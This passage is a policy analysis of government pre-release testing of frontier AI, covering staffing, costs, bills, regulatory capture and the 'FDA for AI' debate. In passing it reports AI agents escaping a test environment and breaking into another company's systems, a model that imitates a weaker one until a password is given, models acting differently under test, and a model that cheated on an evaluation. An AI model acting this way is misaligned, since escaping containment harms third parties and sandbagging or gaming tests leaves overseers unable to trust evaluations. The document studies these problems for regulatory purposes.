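More staff would clearly have helped in only a few of the earlier cases. The best example is Europe's 2014 review, which found bad loans that earlier tests had missed. A bigger team could have found Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses sooner, and more reviewers might have prevented some of the poor drug approvals made just before deadlines. More FAA engineers might have caught the problem with MCAS, but only if they had known about the change to it.

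Two items in the table that cost little compared with hiring 100 people would have done more. A duty to report every change would have dealt with the MCAS problem directly. A standard fixed in advance wouldn't have stopped the FDA from approving Aduhelm on different grounds, but it would have made the switch harder to defend.

Several failures would have happened even with more resources. The reviews of Dexia and of the 787's battery didn't cover the problems that later occurred, and a government that tests for five named hazards will likewise miss a sixth. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors found its problems but didn't make the bank fix them, so staff who find a hazard also need the power and willingness to act.

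### What Congress and the White House have proposed

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress that would give the government power to block a dangerous model. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, but they differ on who would do the testing and what a model would have to pass.

| Bill | Who tests | What a model needs |
|---|---|---|
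| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers | No binding federal safety standard |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Compliance with government safety standards |

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give verifiers strong access to AI developers, more than the FAA got from Boeing on MCAS. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier could see unredacted records, question staff and examine models that the company uses only internally. It would have to report at least every six months, send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, and describe any limits on its access.

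But the bill would also have private verifiers make a judgment that even AISI has never attempted. They would assess whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its risk of catastrophe, which is close to finding the model "safe enough for its use". Stein and colleagues think private auditors can check a company's governance and run standard benchmarks, but that public bodies should be directly involved in the sensitive tests for critical risks.

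The MONITOR Act, which Sen. Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, would come closest to approval regulation. Its effect would depend on the regulator's staff. The Institute for Security and Technology said similarly that an earlier proposal for a federal gate on new models would bind developers only as far as the US testing center had the people and tools to keep up with releases. An overloaded regulator would have to hold models back or approve them without close review, and the evidence on drug deadlines suggests it would often approve them.

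The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, follows Stein and colleagues' advice most closely. Its evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before release. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 people, which was too few. An office of that size at each of five developers would bring the total to 225, which happens to be the minimum given above for reporting that a hazard didn't turn up. Both calculations suggest that carrying out the bill would take a workforce several times the size of the US center's.

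Outside auditors may start work before any of these bills becomes law. Leading AI companies agreed to hire them in a September 2026 accord with the White House, and Hashim and colleagues report a deadline of December 31. The auditors could help find hazards, particularly if they see internal records that government testers don't. But the accord is voluntary, so a company can legally limit what its auditor sees.

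The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centers as outside assessors. These centers could also supply testers, since they already have secure buildings, technical staff and Defense Department contracts. Using them is probably the quickest way to give the US more testers, although they would need time to learn how to test frontier models.

### Cost, capture and delay

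A testing body of 225 people would cost about $56 million a year at $250,000 each. Computing for 300 attempts at each task, at 50 million tokens an attempt, would add about $3.2 million a year for hacking alone, or perhaps $16 million for all five hazards. The total of $72 million is more than seven times the US center's budget, but AISI already has more than that, and it is about 4% of what the FDA spends on human drug review. Allowing a billion tokens for every attempt would raise the computing cost to around $320 million, which the body couldn't afford, so it would have to save the longest runs for the few tasks where they matter most.

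Congress has considered a sum of about the right size. Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wrote a June draft bill that led to the FRONTIER Act. The draft would authorize $100 million a year through fiscal 2029, on top of fees for licensing verifiers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money.

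Developers could pay instead. Charging the FDA's $4.6 million application fee for each of 15 models would raise $69 million, nearly the whole cost. Under the July FRONTIER text, fees cover only the cost of registering developers. Relying on fees would be riskier than it is for drugs, because nearly all the money would come from five developers, and losing one could cut the testers' income by a fifth. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring a minimum of public funding, as it does for the FDA.

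Private verifiers raise a more serious worry about capture, meaning that reviewers come to serve the firms they review. A verifier that a developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient if it wants to keep the contract. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes such verifiers, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that AI changes too fast for fixed rules. He says a competitive market would work better, provided verifiers are "accountable for real-world outcomes". The July bill partly holds them accountable. A verifier could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. The June draft was less reassuring because verifiers would be immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited, according to a summary from the Office of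 Rep. Lori Trahan.

If verifiers compete for customers, the most lenient one could attract developers long before a disaster exposed its leniency. Having the regulator assign each developer a verifier, paid from a common fund, would be safer.

Government testers can be captured too. The FAA's Boeing office adopted the company's schedule as its own, and evaluators who work inside an AI company every day might do the same. Rotating them would help, but newcomers can be slow to contradict their predecessors, as the Fed's new supervisors were at Silicon Valley Bank.

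Companies can also influence the rules. In a coalition letter, the advocacy group ARI (2026) urges the Senate to let the government set safety standards and to make independent audits mandatory. A month later, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Lawmakers should listen to a developer's advice on methods, because it may know better than Congress which tests are practical, but that knowledge doesn't justify letting it choose the standard.

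Sixty days of testing would also delay useful models, including ones that could help defenders find flaws in their software before attackers do. Economists who studied drug user fees found that the benefits of faster access probably outweighed the harm from unsafe approvals, and the same could be true of AI. But testers can start on earlier versions, and trusted partners could use a model for defense while the tests continue. Hiring more testers also shortens the wait, though testing can't take less time than a single attempt.

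Putting the bills into effect may take longer than any test. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. The FRONTIER Act could take as long, because the government would have up to 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would then have a year from the first suitable license to hire a verifier. The 2009 bank test took ten weeks because three agencies already employed the people who ran it. No US agency has a comparable pool of AI testers, so the government would have to start hiring, or borrow staff from the research centers, well before a law took effect.

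## Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The minimums in the previous section use numbers from drug, aircraft and bank regulation, which makes sense only if reviewing an AI model is similar work. In 2024 Carpenter and Ezell examined the comparison with drugs by listing the conditions that make approval regulation workable at the FDA and asking whether frontier AI met them. They found that it mostly didn't, but said it might later.

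### Five conditions, in 2024 and in 2026

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI in 2024 | Change by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | The same molecule in every pharmacy | Developers and customers could alter a model after release | Harder to define, because tools and computing time now matter more |
| Known firms | Each drug has a company that answers for it | A few well-known developers, in an industry regulators knew little about | Clearer in the US, with several Chinese developers close behind |
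| Measurable risks | Familiar side effects and large samples | No established signs of catastrophic harm | Better tests of hacking, less progress elsewhere |
| Observable testing | The FDA knows about US trials and sees the data | Developers shared what they chose | Some legal duties to disclose |
| Enforceable limits | Doctors and insurers avoid unapproved drugs | Little to stop a secret or foreign model | The White House has held back US models |

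Lawmakers have usually defined a frontier model by the computing used to train it, often with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain why this works badly. OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and math because OpenAI had trained it to reason before answering. A law would also have to settle whether to count the computing used in a training run that failed and was restarted, or the computing used to produce training data with an older model. Any answer would give developers a way to stay just under the threshold.

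Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies that spend heavily on AI rather than regulating individual models. They count five to ten such companies in the US. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal combines the two approaches, according to Quartz (2026). It would cover models above 10^25 operations if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. These criteria determine who has to submit to testing, but a tester still has to specify which version of a model and which tools the finding covers.

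Observing the tests has become somewhat easier. California, New York and Illinois now have laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But AI developers still face far less scrutiny than banks. Carpenter and Ezell note that regulators track hundreds of indicators for each bank every quarter, and that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

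The biggest change is in enforcement. When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June 2026, it used export controls that barred foreign nationals, even those living in the US, from using Fable and Mythos. According to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone. The government can therefore stop a release, at least by an American company, but it is less clear whether it may legally do so routinely. In a Lawfare interview, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, discussed why the executive branch lacks clear legal authority to require vetting.

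Carpenter and Ezell said the two greatest obstacles were enforcing the rules and, perhaps more important, measuring the risk. Governments have since made progress on enforcement, but much less on measurement.

### Changing models and unknown risks

A drug company needs permission to change its pill substantially, and patients can't change the molecule. A model's abilities depend on its tools, how long it may work and any further training, and customers can often change all of these. Carpenter and Ezell point out that such changes also make it hard to pool experience. The FDA can combine reports from thousands of patients on one drug, but an incident with one customer's version of a model may not apply to another's.

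Retesting altered models takes more staff. Suppose each of 15 models a year gets four significant updates, and testing an update takes a quarter of the work of a full test. The workload is then

15 × (1 + 4 × 0.25) = 30 full tests,

which is twice as many. Testers also need a rule for which changes matter, like the one the FDA uses to sort thousands of manufacturing changes.

A dishonest developer could submit one model and release another. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for FAA-style approval of AI, calls this model substitution. If testers had the weights, they could easily check that the submitted and released files match. But the developer could still hide what the model can do, since researchers have shown that a model can imitate a weaker one until someone enters a password.

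Many AI harms also lack a base rate, a known frequency to start from. The economist Frank Knight used "uncertainty" for cases in which people can list the possible events but can't give them probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell think AI may be worse than that, because it may cause harms that nobody has listed.

Extra testers can't establish how often people will try to misuse a model. Suppose they find that a safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts. If criminals make 1,000 serious attempts a year, it will fail about once, and if they make a million, about 1,000 times. The FDA knows roughly how many people have high blood pressure, but nobody knows how many people will try to build a weapon with a chatbot. A government would learn more about that from police work, intelligence and incident reports than from more tests. Carpenter and Ezell warn that useful incident reporting takes time to develop,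 since drug regulators have been working on theirs for decades.

### Users who look for failures

Some users of AI models deliberately look for ways to do the most damage with them, which patients don't do with drugs. Bank regulators have the closest experience, because banks look for weaknesses in the Fed's models, but unlike banks, people who attack AI models can stay anonymous.

Testing can't stop at release, because attackers keep looking for new ways around a model's safeguards. The case of Fable shows how quickly a finding can become outdated. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, reports that another company found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had played no part in the earlier tests. The government then imposed the export controls. A testing body with some staff in reserve could have reproduced the attack, tried it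 on rival models and published what it found. It would need those staff at short notice because a new attack may work on several companies' models at once.

### Danger before the release

An AI model can do harm before its developer has decided whether to sell it, whereas a drug that fails in trials usually never reaches the market. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to LawAI (2026). Within weeks, Anthropic, Meta and AISI disclosed their own containment failures. Spies or criminals could also steal an unreleased model.

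The FDA partly addresses dangers that arise before a product is sold, since a company needs its permission before testing a drug on people. *Certified Safe* similarly proposes requiring approval before a large training run and again before release. It expects secret training to be fairly easy to detect, because few data centers are big enough for such a run. It considers secret use much harder to prevent, because a company can run a model on its own computers without any customer noticing.

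Some proposals would make developers evaluate an internal model before using it to build the next one. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is generally wary of new AI rules but finds this idea practical in principle. The difficulty is deciding who would set the criteria and judge whether a model is safe enough to use this way. If the government did, it would need people at each developer throughout the year. This would require more staff than testing finished models and would be more like supervising a bank than reviewing a drug.

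### Open weights and foreign developers

Foreign drug companies submit to the FDA because they want to sell in the US, where doctors and insurers mostly won't prescribe or cover an unapproved drug. Anyone can download open weights without going through a doctor or an insurer. Several American developers could also be waiting for approval while a Chinese competitor releases a similar model. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* likewise questions why foreign companies would submit to the US-led standards body that Hassabis has proposed.

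In AISI's hacking tests, the best open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. A 60-day hold on releasing closed models would use up 28% to 49% of their lead. The loss would be smaller if open developers learn partly by copying released models, because the hold would then slow them too.

Open weights make testing a model cheaper, but they make a bad result less useful because a government can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Governments therefore also need to fund fixing vulnerable software and preparing for attacks.

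Carpenter and Ezell expect international agreement to matter more for AI than for drugs. They see some reason for optimism in Europe's drug rules, which were long looser than those of the US. Europe tightened them, even though many people had expected countries to compete by lowering their standards.

### Short-lived models and expensive experts

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay by critics of approval regulation, says that models often last only 10 to 15 months. A year of review would take up most or all of that time, and even 60 days would take up 13% to 20%. For a drug that stays on sale for 20 years, a year of review takes up only 5%.

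The pace also affects staffing. With 15 models a year and 60 days for each, an average of

15 × 60 / 365 ≈ 2.5

models would be under review at any time. But developers often release models within days of each other to keep up with competitors. If five arrived together, testers would need twice the usual staff, or some developers would have to wait. On the other hand, short lives leave testers fewer old models to watch.

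Governments also have to hire from the small group of people whom AI developers want most. Drug regulators have a similar problem. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) calls the revolving door between them and industry an endemic challenge. But AI developers can pay unusually well, and a new agency has no reserve of experienced staff.

Competing for these people would raise a testing body's cost more than its headcount. If 50 of the 225 people suggested earlier each cost $1 million a year instead of $250,000, the annual budget would rise from about $72 million to $110 million. Sexton wants Congress to give the US testing center at least $100 million, and puts its current budget at $15 million. That figure is higher than in other accounts but still far too low.

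### What is easier with a model

AI is easier to test in one respect: a tester can copy a model and run the copies side by side, changing one thing at a time. A drug trial can't give the same patient both the drug and the placebo under identical conditions, so it has to compare different people and rely on random assignment to make the groups similar. Aircraft testers can't repeatedly crash the same airplane.

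Copying also makes a developer's results much cheaper to check. *Certified Safe* suggests that the regulator repeat a random or secret sample of the developer's tests. Suppose a company has falsified 5% of its results and the regulator repeats 60 tests chosen at random. The chance of picking at least one false result is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%.

The FDA can't rerun a trial with thousands of patients, but an AI regulator could rerun a developer's tests and compare the results. Models behave somewhat randomly, so a single mismatch wouldn't prove fraud, but the regulator would know where to look. This saves work only if the regulator has the developer's test records, which government testers have no known right to see.

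AI can also do some of the reviewing. Staff would need about 158 hours per model to read every attempt in AISI's cheating test. If software flagged a tenth of the attempts, and staff read those plus a random tenth of the rest, they would need about 30 hours. In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft, Carpenter (2024) suggests that much of AI regulation may consist of labs and models monitoring one another. That would probably work best with very different models, since models trained on similar data may overlook the same problems.

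### Problems the older regimes share

Some of the objections to AI testing also apply to testing drugs, aircraft and banks. Carpenter and Ezell compare attempts to provoke AI models into bad behavior with bank stress tests, because both cover only scenarios someone has thought of. They mention what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, which is assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac made roughly that mistake with house prices.

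AI testers will probably have to rely on developers' knowledge, much as aircraft regulators already rely on manufacturers'. The FAA leaves most findings to manufacturers' employees because it couldn't replace their expertise.

There is a precedent for products that detect when they are being tested. *Certified Safe* describes how Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions in laboratory tests but not in normal driving. The company gave regulators false explanations until an employee defied instructions and told them the truth in 2015. Volkswagen's engineers designed this deception deliberately, but an AI model may learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, so even an honest employee might not know there was anything to report.

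Follow-up after approval is also weak in drug regulation. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had committed to 85 further studies. Five years later, the makers had fulfilled 26 of those commitments (31%). A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that AI rules focus too much on tests and too little on how systems behave in use. The drug record supports this concern, but it also suggests that a regulator loses much of its influence once a product is on sale.

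### The debate over an "FDA for AI"

FDA-style approval for AI has prominent supporters. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped create modern AI, said in October 2026 that AI companies should have to convince a regulator before a release, as drug companies do at a cost of around a billion dollars (凤凰网, *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), in Chinese). Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, had said earlier that the administration was considering requiring models to be "proven safe" before release, "just like an FDA drug". The White House chief of staff then partly retracted this.

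*Certified Safe* makes the most detailed case for approval regulation. It argues that developers know far more about their models than the public does, and that needing approval gives them a reason to share what they know. It also argues that a regulator with the power to recall a model already controls its release in practice. But it grades 12 obstacles and calls five of them "deep", meaning that approval regulation can't succeed without significant further work. Two of the five are writing a complete list of safety requirements and showing by experiment that a model meets them.

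The AI Now Institute takes no position on whether the US needs a new agency, although some people cite it in support of an "FDA for AI". It thinks approval before sale could be the most powerful point at which to regulate, but that the FDA's methods suit specific applications better than the general models underneath them. A reviewer can check whether a tool reads X-rays accurately, but can't list everything a general model might do. For general models, the Institute suggests learning from how financial regulators handle risks to the whole system. It also wants companies to prove that their products have benefits, which AI safety tests don't measure.

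Carpenter and Ezell expect lighter rules to teach governments what a stricter AI regime would need, but they don't claim that approval regulation for AI is necessary or that it is impossible. The US government learned to regulate drugs by starting with lighter rules. In 1906 Congress let the government act only against products already on sale. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poison used in antifreeze killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required evidence of safety before sale but gave the FDA only 60 days to object. In 1962, after another disaster, Congress also required proof that drugs work.

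Some AI disasters might be too large to learn from, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the time for lighter rules has passed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that binding rules would have been premature in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take. He now wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release, but only over hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated AI research that speeds up the other three. Limiting the power to named hazards makes it more practical, because testers wouldn't have to judge whether a model is safe in general. OpenAI's plan is weaker because, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, its evaluator couldn't block a release.

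Critics of approval regulation start with the harm caused by delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* points to beta blockers, a class of heart drugs. The FDA approved propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The essay cites estimates of thousands of deaths a year from such delays, and argues that delaying a general-purpose model could do even more harm. It adds that start-ups, unlike large companies, can't survive a long review, and that licensing a tool that produces speech may violate the First Amendment.

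The best answer to the first argument is that those delays came before user fees paid for more reviewers. Reviews then became much faster, and the FDA kept its power to refuse approval. The point about start-ups is harder to answer if approval costs anything like a billion dollars, but it matters less if the rules cover only companies that already spend that much on AI research. Courts would have to settle the question about speech.

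The Cato Institute's main worry is that an agency with the power to decide when a model may go on sale could use it to punish companies the president dislikes. Companies could also never be sure what would count as safe. The June episode strongly supports this argument. According to Cato, the government relied on verbal evidence and produced no expert evaluation, and Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get the controls lifted.

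Supporters of mandatory vetting draw the opposite conclusion from the same events. Sexton argues that the government can already veto releases, so the only choice is whether rules govern that veto. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) proposes letting the executive branch temporarily restrict a model, subject to public disclosure and court review. Cato partly agrees. It thinks FDA-style approval is a poor fit for AI but that the White House's informal version is worse. It asks Congress for a law with clear limits that covers only significant risks.

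Critics also accept more testing than one might expect from the argument over approval. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) notes that the major developers have generally not objected to giving the government access, but questions how the government will use that access.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about who should bear the burden of proof when a test is inconclusive. The FDA puts it on the company, so a drug without enough evidence stays off the market. Critics would mostly put it on the government, which would have to show that a model is dangerous before holding it back. The choice matters more for AI than for drugs because AI tests are so often inconclusive. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, produced no usable result because the model cheated. A result like that would probably have kept the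 model off the market under the FDA's rule, whereas the model would have gone on sale under the critics' rule.
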